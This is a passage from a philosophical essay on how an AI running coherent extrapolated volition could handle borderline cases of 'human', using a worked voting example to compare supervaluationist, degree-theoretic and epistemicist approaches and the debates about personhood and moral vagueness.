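If the AI chooses A, it rules out cutoffs 6 to 10, and if it chooses B, it rules out cutoffs 0 to 5. Suppose there is a second vote, in which policy D wins at cutoffs 0 to 2 and policy E wins at cutoffs 3 to 10. If this were the only vote, D would have a 3/11 chance of being chosen. If the AI has already chosen A, six cutoffs remain and D wins at three of them, so its chance is 1/2. If the AI has chosen B, D has no chance. Before either vote, D's chance is therefore 6/11 × 1/2 + 5/11 × 0 = 3/11, the same as if the second vote were the only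 one. The AI thus makes each choice with the same odds as it would on its own, and it never acts on two incompatible definitions.

To do this, the AI must remember which cutoffs remain and which policies it has chosen. Any copies of the AI, and any system that ran a later round of the extrapolation, would need the same information. Otherwise one copy might start an expensive project using a definition that includes Vera, and another might cancel it using a definition that excludes her.

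The scoreboard also makes the AI's answers depend on the order of the questions. If the AI works up from stage 1 and has counted everyone through stage 5 as human, there is a 5/6 chance that it will count Vera too. If it works down from stage 10 and has rejected stages 10 to 7, her chance is 1/7. Before the questions begin, her chance is 5/11 in either order. Williams uses the same reasoning to explain why people who classify a row of colour patches from red to orange feel pressure to keep saying "red". He admits that people also go back and change their earlier answers, which his model does not predict.

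Following the scoreboard keeps the AI consistent, which prevents waste, but it also makes the effects of a random choice permanent. If the AI randomly chose A in a single close vote, it would have to treat Vera as not human in every later decision, including decisions that matter far more to her.

### Whether the AI may wait

Elga put a different puzzle to Williams in comments on an early version of the paper. Alpha can now also accept a few dollars, worth 1, to make the same decision five minutes later. Caprice forbids him to wait, even though he seems to give up nothing and gain a little by waiting. It forbids this because waiting is not best whether or not he is Omega, given that he knows he will then choose at random with even odds. If he is Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, which is less than the 100 he would get by investing now. If he is not Omega, waiting is worth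 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94, which is worse than the −90 he would get by refusing now.

This result would be alarming for an AI, because it might rush into something irreversible even when a delay would have a small benefit and no downside.

One reply is that Alpha can choose a plan. "Wait, then invest" is worth 101 if he is Omega, and "wait, then refuse" is worth −89 if he is not, so the best plan begins with waiting in both cases. But people can't plan for everything, and the later offer might depend on something Alpha has never thought about, such as a vote at the United Nations. Williams therefore considers giving each precisification a complete plan for every possible situation and requiring only that each of Alpha's actions fit a plan that remains on the scoreboard. Every such plan has him wait. The drawback is that this no longer explains his action by what he believes and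 wants at the time.

Williams is more attracted to a reply he calls mind-making. He assumes that Alpha expects to act rationally later. If Alpha is Omega, the rational choice will be to invest, so on that precisification Alpha should be certain that he will invest, and waiting is worth 101. If Alpha is not Omega, he should be certain that he will refuse, and waiting is worth −89. Waiting is then the best option on both precisifications. These beliefs do not match the even odds that Alpha knows about, but Williams thinks this is acceptable because the assumption that Alpha will be rational is extra information about how the random choice will turn out.

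After investing, Alpha must also be able to regard his past choice as rational, and he can't do so on the precisifications where he is not Omega. Williams therefore has him rule those out in his beliefs, not only on the scoreboard. In choosing to invest, Alpha makes up his mind that he is Omega, although he knows he had no grounds for it.

An AI would probably do better without this last step. Williams credits Michael Caie with the point that someone can keep track of a complete plan by adopting the beliefs and values that justify it. An AI could instead draw a cutoff at random, remember it and apply it in every later case, without believing it was correct. If the AI made up its mind in Williams's sense after drawing 4, it would sincerely tell Vera's family that she was not human, based only on a random number.

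### Random choice and irreversible decisions

Williams calls the AI's choice between A and B weakly permissible, not fully permissible. Whichever the AI chooses, it remains indeterminate whether it acted as it should have. But a critic who condemned the choice of A would have to assume that the cutoff was 6 or higher, and so take a side on an indeterminate question. A critic who stays neutral on that question therefore cannot condemn the choice. Williams compares it to an act that the law has decriminalised but not made legal.

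That is a low standard for a decision that affects everyone. Williams accepts that tossing a coin seems callous when the stakes are high, and attributes this to the method's unreliability. An AI that chose A and made up its mind accordingly would have to admit that it had a 5/11 chance of doing what it now considers wrong. Williams treats this as a fault in the agent, not the action, since even an unreliable coffee machine sometimes makes great coffee. But people deciding whether to build the AI would care how reliable it is.

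Williams therefore treats arbitrary choice as a last resort. In one of his cases, Alpha will receive some goods in return for hard labour, and can either do the labour before entering the Cabinet or leave it for Omega. Leaving it may force a stranger to labour for Alpha's goods. Alpha should do the labour before entering, because only that option is clearly permissible.

CEV may offer a similar solution, because Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave a problem pending if the extrapolation gives no clear result. Whether the AI can do this here depends on how the designers word its instructions. If adopting neither policy is permissible at every cutoff, though never best, the AI should adopt neither. If the AI must always do what is best, adopting neither is wrong at every cutoff, and the AI has to choose A or B at random. That choice might be irreversible, so the first kind of instruction seems much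 safer.

Sometimes the AI can't avoid choosing, perhaps because doing nothing would have the same effect as A. People might then ask for a public lottery with six tickets for A and five for B. Under Williams's theory, the AI should refuse, because at each cutoff either A or B is a better choice than the lottery. At cutoff 4, for example, A is certain to be right and the lottery has a 6/11 chance, while at cutoff 8, B is certain to be right and the lottery has a 5/11 chance. The AI must instead choose at random itself, even though the odds are the same. Williams finds this preference for making one's own decisions "intriguing and puzzling" but sees no argument that it is mistaken. But an AI has at least one reason to prefer the lottery, because people could check that it was fair. If they cared enough about this, the lottery could be best at every cutoff.

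It is also unclear whether a theory about survival applies to "human". Williams argues for inconstancy from the assumption that a selfish person cares about exactly those future people who are himself, and he is wary of extending the conclusion to every kind of indeterminacy. In *Indeterminacy and normative silence*, Williams (2012) asks why people react so differently to different indeterminate cases, and why philosophers cannot agree on the proper reaction to borderline ones. He describes indeterminacy as normatively silent, which suggests that calling a case indeterminate does not by itself settle how to respond to it.

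Matti Eklund objects that this view is either the same as a traditional view that Williams rejects, on which "indeterminacy" is a label for several different phenomena, or a radical view that Williams's arguments do not support well enough. Either way, the AI could not infer that it should choose at random just from the fact that Vera is a borderline case. Its designers would need a reason specific to the word "human". In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams leaves open whether people should respond to moral indeterminacy by making up their minds, by treating it as ordinary uncertainty, or by acting on degrees of truth.

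## If being human comes in degrees, what does the AI do with the degrees?

A person at stage 1 still has most of an ordinary human body and mind, while a person at stage 10 has very little of either. Supervaluationists nevertheless give them the same status. Degree theorists think a statement can be true to any degree from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true), and that "this person is human" is much truer at stage 1 than at stage 10.

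The mathematics began in electrical engineering with *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965), which introduced sets that things belong to by degrees. An ordinary set either contains Vera or doesn't, but she could belong to the fuzzy set of humans to degree 0.45. *Truth, Belief, and Vagueness* (Machina, 1976) used this idea in a logic for vague statements, and *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (Nicholas Smith, 2008) defended degrees of truth at length.

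*Nicholas JJ Smith* (Williams 2011), a review of Smith's book, explains why Smith thinks degrees are unavoidable. Smith defines vagueness as a kind of closeness. "Bald" is vague because when two people have very similar hair, the claims that each is bald are very similar in truth. Under bivalence, every claim is either true or false, so in a row of people with gradually less hair, the claims about two almost identical neighbours would differ completely in truth. Adding a third status would not help much, since there would still be a jump into it and another out of it.

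Machina warns against confusing a degree of truth with a degree of certainty, or with how close a false statement comes to being true. "All crows are black" is simply false if a few crows are not black, even though nearly all of them are. So "Vera is human to degree 0.45" means that she is human to some extent and not human to some extent, rather than that she narrowly fails to be human.

For the voting example, suppose that "a person at stage *k* is human" is true to degree (11 − *k*)/11. The unenhanced are human to degree 1, people at stage 1 to degree 10/11, Vera (stage 6) to degree 5/11, Omar (stage 7) to degree 4/11, and anyone at stage 11 to degree 0.

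### Rules for combining degrees

Degree theorists also have to say how true a compound statement is. Machina calculates this from the degrees of truth of the statement's parts, using rules that the logician Jan Łukasiewicz had devised for another purpose.

| Form | Degree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| not *p* | 1 minus the degree of *p* | "Vera is not human": 6/11 |
| *p* and *q* | the lower of the two degrees | "Vera is human and Omar is human": 4/11 |
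| *p* or *q* | the higher of the two degrees | "Vera is human or Omar is human": 5/11 |
| if *p*, then *q* | 1 if *q* is at least as true as *p*; otherwise 1 minus the drop from *p* to *q* | "If Vera is human, Omar is human": 10/11 |

If every part has degree 0 or 1, these rules give the same results as classical logic. The rule for "if" is the least obvious. A classical logician can read "if *p*, then *q*" as "not *p*, or *q*", but with degrees this reading would make "if Vera is human, then Vera is human" true only to degree 6/11. Machina wants such a statement to be completely true. When the second part of a conditional is less true than the first, he wants the conditional's degree to fall below 1 by exactly that difference.

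Degrees also let Machina keep the principle that "Vera is human" is true if and only if Vera is human, a principle that causes trouble for believers in truth-value gaps. If both sides are true to degree 5/11, the degree of truth doesn't drop from either side to the other, so the principle is completely true.

However, two classical laws no longer hold completely. "Vera is human or Vera is not human" has degree 6/11, and "Vera is human and Vera is not human" has degree 5/11. Machina accepts this because statements of the first kind are never less than half true and statements of the second kind are never more than half true. He imagines a gardener, Horatio, who soaks a flower bed and throws petunias on top of the mud. Horatio partly planted them and partly didn't, so Machina concludes that to some extent he both planted them and didn't plant them.

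Smith uses the same rules for "not", "and" and "or" but keeps classical logic. For him, a conclusion follows from a premise if it is at least half true whenever the premise is more than half true. By this test, "Vera is human or Vera is not human" is a logical truth, because it is never less than half true. Williams objects that logic is supposed to guide belief, yet Smith would have the AI believe this "logical truth" only to degree 6/11, since he thinks that someone who knows a statement is half true should believe it to degree one half. Williams suggests a stricter test, on which a conclusion follows only if it can never be less true than the premise. That test would fit Smith's account of belief, but the resulting logic would not be classical.

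### The sorites argument, step by step

The short row has eleven steps, from "if stage 0 is human, so is stage 1" to "if stage 10 is human, so is stage 11". In each step, the second part is 1/11 less true than the first, so the step is true to degree 1 − 1/11 = 10/11. The argument starts from "stage 0 is human", which is completely true, yet its conclusion, "stage 11 is human", is completely false.

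Machina explains this by showing that *modus ponens* can lose a little truth with each use. If *p* is true to degree *m* and "if *p*, then *q*" is true to degree *n*, *q* is guaranteed only to be true to at least degree *m* + *n* − 1. That minimum is 10/11 at stage 1 (1 + 10/11 − 1), 9/11 at stage 2 (10/11 + 10/11 − 1), and 0 after eleven steps. In the long row of 10,001 people, with degrees falling evenly, each conditional would be true to degree 0.9999, which is easy to mistake for 1.

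Rewording the steps changes the result. Take "it is not the case that stage 5 is human and stage 6 is not". "Stage 5 is human" and "stage 6 is not human" both have degree 6/11, so their conjunction does too, and its negation has degree 5/11. Machina thinks this is right, because he finds the paradox much less plausible in this form. But Williams's handbook chapter presents the paradox of the bald man in this form and describes its premises as compelling. By the same calculation, "some stage is the last human one" is true only to degree 6/11, whereas epistemicists and supervaluationists both count it as true.

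### "Stage 5 is human and stage 4 is not"

Nobody should accept that a person at stage 5 is human and a person at stage 4 is not. The person at stage 4 is less enhanced, so the statement breaks a penumbral connection. But "stage 5 is human" has degree 6/11 and "stage 4 is not human" has degree 4/11, so the statement is true to degree 4/11. "Stage 4 is human and stage 5 is not", which at least gets the order right, is only slightly truer, at 5/11. Stranger still, the rules make "if stage 5 is human, so is stage 4" completely true while making its exact counterexample partly true.

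A new rule for "and" would not solve the problem if it still used only the degrees of the parts. Fine gave much the same argument against a third truth value. The parts of "stage 6 is human and stage 6 is human" and "stage 6 is human and stage 5 is not" all have degree 5/11, but the first statement should have degree 5/11 and the second 0. Fuzzy logicians have a stricter "and", which adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. It correctly gives 0 to "stage 5 is human and stage 4 is not", but it also gives 0 to "Vera is human and Vera is human".

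In *Quantitative supervaluationism*, Iacona and Iaquinto (2025) take a similar example from Williamson. As a man drifts off to sleep, there is a moment when "he is awake" and "he is asleep" are equally true. The standard rules then make "he is awake and he is asleep" just as true as either part, though he can't be both at once.

Smith replies that such objections depend too heavily on intuition. When researchers ask people about borderline cases, they disagree with one another and even with themselves. Even a regular pattern of answers might not reveal what words mean. If people always wrote some sentences in red and others in green, it wouldn't follow that the sentences' meanings required those colours. Similarly, understanding "and" perfectly well need not settle how someone should judge a compound statement about borderline cases.

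This is a reasonable defence of "Vera is and isn't human", which many people might say. It is less convincing for stages 4 and 5. Anyone who counted the more enhanced person as human and excluded the less enhanced one would have the order of the row wrong, and designers would want the AI to avoid that mistake whatever a survey found.

### Degrees that behave like probabilities

Dorothy Edgington proposes degrees, which she calls verities, that avoid the problem. Decock and Douven (2017) describe them as degrees of closeness to clear truth that have the mathematical structure of probabilities. A conjunction can therefore have a verity of 0 even when neither part does, just as the probability of "the die shows a six and the die shows a one" is 0 although each part has a probability of 1/6. Edgington does not regard verities as truth values in addition to true and false. *Verities and truth-values*,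 a chapter on her theory, argues that her reasons for this presuppose a particular conception of truth.

Iacona and Iaquinto show how to get such degrees from sharp definitions. They give each admissible precisification a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The degree of a statement is the total weight of the precisifications on which it is true. If the eleven cutoffs have equal weight, "Vera is human" still has degree 5/11, because it is true on five of them. The simple statements about the other stages also keep their degrees, but many compound statements do not.

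| Statement | Standard rules | Equal weight for each cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 5 is human and stage 4 is not | 4/11 | 0 |
| Stage 4 is human and stage 5 is not | 5/11 | 1/11 |
| Vera is human or Vera is not human | 6/11 | 1 |
| Some stage is the last human one | 6/11 | 1 |
| Either A or B is the correct output | 6/11 | 1 |

Verities also explain why people hedge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who won't call a man tall and won't call him average in height, but will say that he is one or the other. Under the standard rule for "or", the hedged statement is only as true as the truer of its two parts, but if the degrees behave like probabilities, it can be much truer than either.

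Edgington compares the sorites to a lottery. In a lottery with eleven tickets, each ticket is very likely to lose, but they certainly won't all lose. On her account, an argument is valid if the conclusion never falls short of complete truth by more than the premises do in total. Each of the eleven steps, in the "not both" wording, falls short by 1/11. Together they fall short by 1, so the conclusion can be completely false even though the reasoning is valid. Unlike Machina, Edgington doesn't have to say that *modus ponens* is slightly unreliable.

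Edgington's account does less well with the single premise that every step preserves humanity. Each cutoff makes exactly one step fail, so on her account this premise has degree 0. Machina, who uses the Łukasiewicz "if", gives it degree 10/11, which makes it easier to see why people find it so plausible. Edgington treats the version of the argument with many separate steps as basic.

In his review of Smith, Williams also recommends degrees based on precisifications. He is struck by how much a theorist can do with the degrees of simple statements alone. Voting also needs only these degrees. To count votes, the AI needs to know how true it is that each person is human, and both kinds of degree can supply the same numbers.

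### What fixes the exact degrees?

Machina admits he cannot see how anybody could be confident that one exact number for a degree was right. He suggests that researchers could find roughly where people begin to feel unsure whether a man is bald, then propose degrees that fit the pattern, as a sort of scientific hypothesis. He adds that exact values usually don't matter in logic, where the order of the degrees is generally enough.

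If the AI used the share of speakers who would call someone human as that person's degree, it would be measuring how much people agree, not how true their statement is. In the imaginary survey, 45 percent would call Vera human, which is very close to 5/11. But if everyone who met her said she was "sort of" human, the share calling her human without qualification would be zero, and that would be a poor reason to give her degree 0.

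Machina's own method depends on why the case is borderline. When different criteria for a word conflict, Machina takes a weighted average. If Vera were human to degree 0.2 judging by her body and 0.7 by her mind, her overall degree would fall between the two, and someone would have to choose the weights. When the rules for using a word do not cover the case, Machina assigns one half. If our use of "human" did not cover stages 1 to 10, everyone there would be human to degree 1/2, whereas under Williamson's default none of them would be human. Machina's rule seems fairer to people for whom there is little usage to go on, but the degree would then fall by half between stage 0 and stage 1, which conflicts with Smith's idea of closeness.

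Edgington doesn't say where verities come from. Decock and Douven suggest that they derive from how our concepts are related in a kind of space. Vera's degree might then depend on how near she is to typical humans and to typical machines. The AI would still need to know which features to include in the space, and how much differences in brain tissue matter compared with differences in reasoning. Deriving degrees from precisifications raises a similar question about weights. Iacona and Iaquinto allow some precisifications to be more admissible than others, so giving all eleven cutoffs equal weight is an assumption, just as giving them equal credence was.

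One person can be more enhanced than another and still be human to the same degree. Iacona and Iaquinto point out that a person two metres tall and a person one centimetre shorter are both clearly tall, although one is taller. Likewise, a man with a pacemaker is more enhanced than a man without one, but both are human to degree 1.

Even with a good method for assigning degrees, it is hard to believe that a man is bald to degree 0.5456 rather than 0.5457. Mark Sainsbury complains that replacing one sharp line with infinitely many does not improve a bad idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies in part that a straight line is a bad model of a circle, but a polygon becomes a better one as it gains sides. This makes exact degrees a useful model but does not show that any particular number is correct.

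Smith agrees that no assignment of exact numbers is uniquely correct. His view, which he calls fuzzy plurivaluationism, allows many acceptable interpretations, each with its own degrees. One might make Vera human to degree 0.42 and another to degree 0.48. The AI can then safely act on results that hold on all of them. If acceptable interpretations disagree about which policy is best, the AI faces the supervaluationist's problem again, with many assignments of degrees instead of many cutoffs.

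### Counting blue objects and counting humans

Suppose the AI somehow has a degree for every person. It still needs an instruction for counting them. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams imagines a bower bird that values nothing but blue objects. There are *N* of them already. If the bird pecks to the right, it creates one more, and if it pecks to the left, it creates two objects that are borderline blue. Which way should it peck? Williams compares three rules for working out the value of the result:

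1. Count the things that are blue.
2. Count the things of which it is true that they are blue.
3. Add up the degrees to which things are blue.

These three rules are equivalent in classical logic but can differ in other theories. Pecking right always gives *N* + 1. Under rule 1, the value of pecking left is unsettled between *N* and *N* + 2. Under rule 2, the value of pecking left is *N* if borderline claims are untrue, so the bird should peck right, but *N* + 2 if borderline claims are both true and false, so the bird should peck left. Under rule 3, pecking left gives *N* + 1.2 if the two objects are each blue to degree 0.6, which favours the left, and *N* + 0.8 if they are each blue to degree 0.4, which favours the right.

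We can count members of the extrapolation base in the same way as blue objects. The 20 borderline people all favour B, and their degrees add up to 2 × (10/11 + 9/11 + ... + 1/11) = 2 × 55/11 = 10. Under rule 3, they add ten votes to B's 45.

| Whose wishes count | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who is human | 56 | unsettled, from 45 to 65 | unsettled |
| Everyone of whom it is true that they are human, if borderline claims are untrue | 56 | 45 | A |
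| Everyone of whom it is true that they are human, if borderline claims are both true and false | 56 | 65 | B |
| Everyone, in proportion to the degree to which they are human | 56 | 55 | A |

Adding the words "it is true that" to the instruction gives the AI a definite answer, but the answer depends on the underlying theory of vagueness and on whether the instruction specifies whom to include or whom to exclude. Suppose the instruction is to count everyone at stages 0 to 11 except those of whom it is true that they are not human. In classical logic, this is equivalent to the earlier instruction. But if borderline claims are untrue, it includes all 20 borderline people and B wins, and if borderline claims are both true and false, it excludes them and A wins. Both results are the reverse of those in the table. A designer who had learned only classical logic might choose between the two wordings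 for style, without noticing that the choice can change who is counted.

Williams doesn't recommend rule 2 or rule 3 over rule 1, but he argues that anyone who thinks vagueness makes a decision indeterminate has to explain why rule 1 is the right reading. For CEV, one reason to choose rule 1 is that it is the most natural reading of "do what humans want". If borderline claims are untrue, rule 2 also excludes people merely for being borderline, which is hard to defend when they are as close to the clear cases as the people at stage 1.

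Adding up degrees gives small differences a small effect. Somebody who moves from stage 5 to stage 6 loses one eleventh of a vote, whereas under a sharp definition with a cutoff of 5 she would lose her whole vote. But the result still depends on the exact degrees and not just their order, even if the order may be enough for logic, as Machina says. Suppose the degree at stage *k* is 1 − (*k*/11)², which falls slowly at first and faster later. The order of the stages is the same, but the 20 borderline people now add 13.6 votes instead of 10, and B wins by 58.6 to 56.

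### Summed degrees and expected votes

An epistemicist AI with equal credence in each cutoff would also expect B to get 55 votes. A person at stage *k* counts as human at 11 − *k* of the eleven cutoffs, those from *k* to 10, so the AI's credence that she is human is (11 − *k*)/11, the same as her degree in the example. The expected number of humans in a group is the sum of the credences that each member is human, so the borderline people contribute 10 expected votes. Averaging B's votes across the eleven cutoffs (45, 47 and so on up to 65) also gives 55.

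The two AIs interpret 55 differently. The epistemicist AI thinks that B has some whole number of votes and that 55 is its average guess at that number. The degree-theorist AI thinks that 55 is the actual amount of B's support, so there is nothing to guess.

Smith combines the two: he thinks that a person's degree of belief in a claim should equal the claim's expected degree of truth. The patient's unclear medical record leaves the AI half confident that she is at stage 3 and half confident that she is at stage 7. She is human to degree 8/11 in the first case and 4/11 in the second, so the AI should believe that she is human to degree 6/11. Under Williams's own theory of indeterminacy, the AI had to keep three separate figures for her.

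Degrees and credences do not give the same result for everything the AI might calculate. Suppose again that it needs the agreement of 95 percent of the base, and that all 101 unenhanced people share a wish that the borderline people oppose. If the AI sums degrees, the base is 111 people and the share who agree is 101/111, or 91.0 percent. An epistemicist AI that averaged the eleven possible percentages would get 91.3 percent. Both are below 95 percent, but in a closer case one could be above the threshold and the other below it.

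The two methods can also choose different policies. Suppose the 20 borderline people are replaced by 30 people who are all at stage 6 and all favour B. Their degrees add up to 30 × 5/11, or about 13.6, so B wins on summed degrees by 58.6 to 56. But at the six cutoffs from 0 to 5, none of them counts, and A wins by 56 to 45. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, an epistemicist AI should choose A, which has a 6/11 chance of being correct. Summing favours B because B wins by more votes at its five cutoffs (75 to 56) than A does at its six.

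An AI that adds up degrees also ignores how harmful each mistake would be. The epistemicist AI switched from A to B when wrongly choosing A became three times as harmful, but the totals would stay at 56 to 55. The two methods are sure to agree only in special cases, such as when the harm of each mistake is proportional to the number of votes by which the wrong policy should have lost.

### A degree of truth is not a share of a vote

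No degree theory implies that someone who is human to degree 5/11 should have 5/11 of a vote. The degree measures how well the word "human" applies to someone, not how much that person matters. Similarly, a woman standing in the doorway of a burning house may be inside it to degree one half, but that doesn't make her life worth half as much as the life of someone in the kitchen.

CEV already gives more weight to strong, clear wishes, and Vera's may be stronger and clearer than those of many people who are human to degree 1. If the AI also multiplied her influence by 5/11, it would be applying a separate moral principle, that people's wishes matter in proportion to how human they are. Some philosophers hold that moral rights come in degrees, but they have to argue for this on moral grounds.

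A designer could accept that "human" comes in degrees and still give a full vote to everyone who is human to a degree above 0. In the example, this would include all 20 borderline people, and B would win by 65 to 56. Or she could give a full vote only to people who are human to degree 1, and A would win by 56 to 45.

### Getting one output

Choosing a minimum degree for a full vote brings back a cutoff. If the AI includes everyone who is human to degree 1/2 or more, the last stage to count is stage 5 (6/11), and A wins by 56 to 55. If the minimum is 0.45, Vera also counts, because 5/11 is about 0.455, and B wins by 57 to 56. Logicians have long used such thresholds, designating some degrees as true enough for the purposes of logic. Machina thinks this is convenient but says he has never understood what idea of truth lies behind it. One half seems less arbitrary than 0.45, since above it a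 person is more human than not. That is a reason to call her human if one has to choose, but not obviously a reason to give her a whole vote and someone slightly below one half nothing.

Instead of applying a threshold to people, the AI could compare the degrees to which each policy is the right one. Williams thinks this gives degree theorists a better rule for choosing than any other theory in *Indeterminate Oughts* that rejects classical logic. Under this rule, an agent should do whatever is permissible to the highest degree. Suppose someone has promised to bring a bower bird something blue and can choose between a blue spoon and a fork that is borderline blue. She should obviously bring the spoon, as the rule requires. If the only alternative to the fork is a red knife, she should bring the fork. A rule that permits every option that isn't clearly wrong would allow her to bring the fork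 even when she could bring the spoon.

In the original vote, "B is the correct output" has the same degree as "Vera is human", 5/11. "A is the correct output" has the higher degree, 6/11, so the AI chooses A. Like a total of votes, this rule ignores the stakes. Williams notes that a similar rule fails under ordinary uncertainty, as the case of the miners shows. The same problem arises with policy C, the reversible trial worth 8 at every cutoff. C is never the best option, so if only the best option is permissible, C is permissible to degree 0.

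The AI could avoid this by weighting each policy's possible values by degree. A is worth 10 to the extent that Vera is not human and 0 to the extent that she is, so its value is 10 × 6/11, or about 5.5. B's value is about 4.5 and C's is 8, so the AI chooses C. An epistemicist AI gets the same figures by averaging over possibilities, but a degree theorist can reach them without assuming an unknown cutoff, just as rule 3 gives two 0.6-blue objects a value of 1.2 without any doubt about their colour. This is probably the best way for a degree theorist to make high-stakes choices, although it requires a numerical value for each outcome as well as a degree for Vera.

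Engineers who use fuzzy sets to control machines solve a similar problem, which they call defuzzification. A heater needs one setting, even if the room is warm to degree 0.6 and cold to degree 0.4. One method selects the setting with the highest degree of support, and another averages the settings, weighted by their degrees. If A meant spending nothing on a project and B meant spending 110 million dollars, the second method would have the AI spend 110 × 5/11 = 50 million dollars. But if the project were a bridge, that could leave it half-built and useless, and many choices an AI might make for humanity have no sensible midpoint.

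The AI could also draw a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and include everyone whose degree is above it. Vera would then have a 5/11 chance of a full vote, equal to her degree, and B would win with the same probability. The AI must use the same draw for everyone, because with separate draws it might include Omar and leave out Vera, although she is less enhanced than he is.

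## Does it matter whether the question is who is human or who ought to count?

Whether Vera is human matters here mainly because it decides whether her wishes count, and someone might think they ought to count even if she isn't human. If the designers told the AI to serve everyone who ought to count, it would have to apply a moral phrase instead of the word "human", and some philosophers think moral vagueness works differently from the vagueness of "bald" or "human".

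### Humans and persons

Mary Anne Warren separated the two questions in a 1973 article on abortion. As McBrayer explains in *Foetal Personhood, Vagueness and Abortion*, she treats "human" as a biological word and "person" as a moral word for members of the moral community. For her, 46 chromosomes of the right type are enough to make someone human. She lists five marks of a person: consciousness, solving problems by reasoning, self-motivated activity, the use of language, and self-awareness. A person needs some combination of these, though Warren doesn't specify which. So a being may be human without being a person, or the reverse.

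The chromosome test doesn't settle Vera's case, because only some of her body still has chromosomes. But she reasons, talks and makes her own plans, so if her artificial parts don't prevent her from being conscious, she is clearly a person. The same is probably true of everyone else at stages 1 to 10. With all 20 of them in the base, policy B wins by 65 to 56. Beings at stage 11 might be persons too, but B would still win unless at least nine of them favoured A.

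A newborn baby is the opposite case, clearly human but with few of Warren's five marks. Stephen Schwarz objects that her list picks out only persons who are currently functioning, and so leaves out adults in a coma or a deep sleep. Robert Larmer thinks the potential for a human-like consciousness is enough. A designer who replaced "human" with "person" would have to choose between these accounts. Vera might become an easy case, but infants and patients with severe brain damage might become hard ones, even though "human" clearly covers most of them.

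### The debate about the foetus

Philosophers have already argued about whether a vague word can be used to decide who has moral standing. Lee Kerckhove and Sara Waller (1998) claimed that "person" is too vague to be of any use in the abortion debate. A fertilised egg develops gradually into a sixteen-year-old, and there seems to be no single moment when it becomes a person. One can therefore argue forwards from the egg that the sixteen-year-old is not a person, or backwards from the sixteen-year-old that the egg is one. In McBrayer's reconstruction, they assume that a word is morally useful only if it is precise or somebody has solved the sorites paradox. "Person" is not precise, and they think nobody has solved the paradox. If they are right, "human" is equally useless as a guide to whose wishes should go into the extrapolation.

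McBrayer takes no side on abortion, or on whether personhood matters to it, but he rejects Kerckhove and Waller's assumption. "Abuse", "reckless driving" and "self-defence" are vague too. No exact number of cruel remarks turns harshness into verbal abuse, yet people need the word "abuse" and often apply it correctly. He adds that Kerckhove and Waller are committed to saying that there are no persons, and no books or tables either. They reply that people can define "book" by stipulation without ethical worries. McBrayer answers that a stipulated definition does not change the ordinary word.

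He then applies each of the three theories to the foetus. He assumes only that some early stage is clearly not a person and some later stage clearly is, and he lets readers choose where these stages fall.

- **Degree theory.** The truer it is that a being is a person, the more moral consideration it deserves. Norman Gillespie had argued in 1977 that a being's rights grow stronger as it develops. Kerckhove and Waller complain that somebody must still decide whether a being that is a person to degree 0.5, or 0.01, has rights. McBrayer replies that rights need not be all or nothing.
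- **Epistemicism.** A man wants to blow up a derelict building that he owns. It is empty all winter and full of people all summer, and the people arrive on some unknown day in spring. He should not blow it up in spring, because he would be taking an unnecessary risk of killing someone. If there is a hidden moment at which a person begins to exist, the range in which it might fall calls for the same caution.
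- **Supervaluationism.** There is no hidden moment to be cautious about. But a being that counts as a person on 500 of 1,000 admissible precisifications could have more moral standing than one that counts on only one of them.

### What carries over to the extrapolation base

McBrayer's defence of vague words carries over well. When the unenhanced vote 70 to 31 for A, the AI can act on the word "human" without settling any borderline cases. His treatment of borderline cases is harder to transfer.

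The owner of the building can wait until winter, when nobody is at risk, but the AI has no risk-free option. If it leaves Vera out, it may deprive a human being of her say. If it lets her in and she is not human, her vote may help to impose B on humans who mostly oppose it. Being cautious about one mistake makes the other more likely, so the AI has to compare how bad they are. If it gives equal credence to each of the eleven cutoffs, Vera has a 5/11 chance of being human. Including her is then the better choice only if wrongly excluding her would be more than 1.2 times as bad as wrongly including her. For someone at stage 10, whose chance is 1/11, wrongful exclusion would have to be more than ten times as bad.

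The owner's choice is easy because killing someone is far more than ten times as bad as leaving a building up for a few more months. It is much less obvious that losing a valid vote is ten times as bad as counting an invalid one. These ratios also apply to each person separately, but an extra vote does no harm or good unless it helps change the result.

Graded rights raise a different problem in a vote, where any share that the AI gives to Vera reduces everyone else's influence. Gillespie was thinking of a conflict between two beings, whose claims are weighed against each other. The earlier objection that being partly human does not make someone matter less is weaker for "person", since "person" is already a moral word. But someone can be owed moral consideration without having a say in decisions. Children, for example, are persons, and states protect them without letting them vote.

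The share of precisifications gives Vera 5/11 again, and McBrayer admits that the result is an odd cross between two theories. It would be strange if the number of ways speakers might have made a word precise determined how much someone matters.

### Can a survey show who ought to count?

*Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (Schoenfield 2016) rests on a similar suspicion about language. Schoenfield addresses robust moral realists, who think that moral truths are necessary and do not depend on how anyone thinks or talks. In her first example, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and some lengths of time in between seem to be borderline cases of what is permissible. Suppose another community uses the word "permissible" slightly more broadly, applying it to looking away for 50 seconds when we do not. If "permissible"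 works like "bald", each community's use gives the word a slightly different boundary, and both communities speak truly.

Schoenfield thinks a realist cannot accept this. She imagines a woman, Cheryl, agonising with her partner over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist arrives with a survey of how their community uses the word "permissible". The couple spend all night analysing the data, find that the word as the community uses it applies to the abortion, and conclude with relief that the abortion is permissible. Studying usage would be a sensible way to find out whether a man counts as bald, but it seems an absurd way to answer a moral question.

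An AI could make the couple's mistake on a much larger scale. An AI told to serve living humans can reasonably study how people use "human", because its designers presumably meant the word in its ordinary sense. But if it is told to serve everyone who ought to count, a survey of how people use "ought to count" seems like the wrong kind of evidence. If the AI relied on that survey, Vera could lose her say just because people used the phrase a little more strictly.

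Williams supports the same point with a thought experiment by Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons. The inhabitants of two planets use "permissible" to guide action and to assign praise and blame. On one planet, their use of the word follows a principle about the consequences of actions, and on the other it follows Kant's categorical imperative. A visitor would think that the two groups disagreed about what is permissible, not that they were talking about different things. So the word seems to keep the same reference despite a large difference in use. Williams considers the reply that a word's reference might still shift slightly even if it resists large shifts. He thinks the example is just as convincing if the two groups disagree only about borderline cases.

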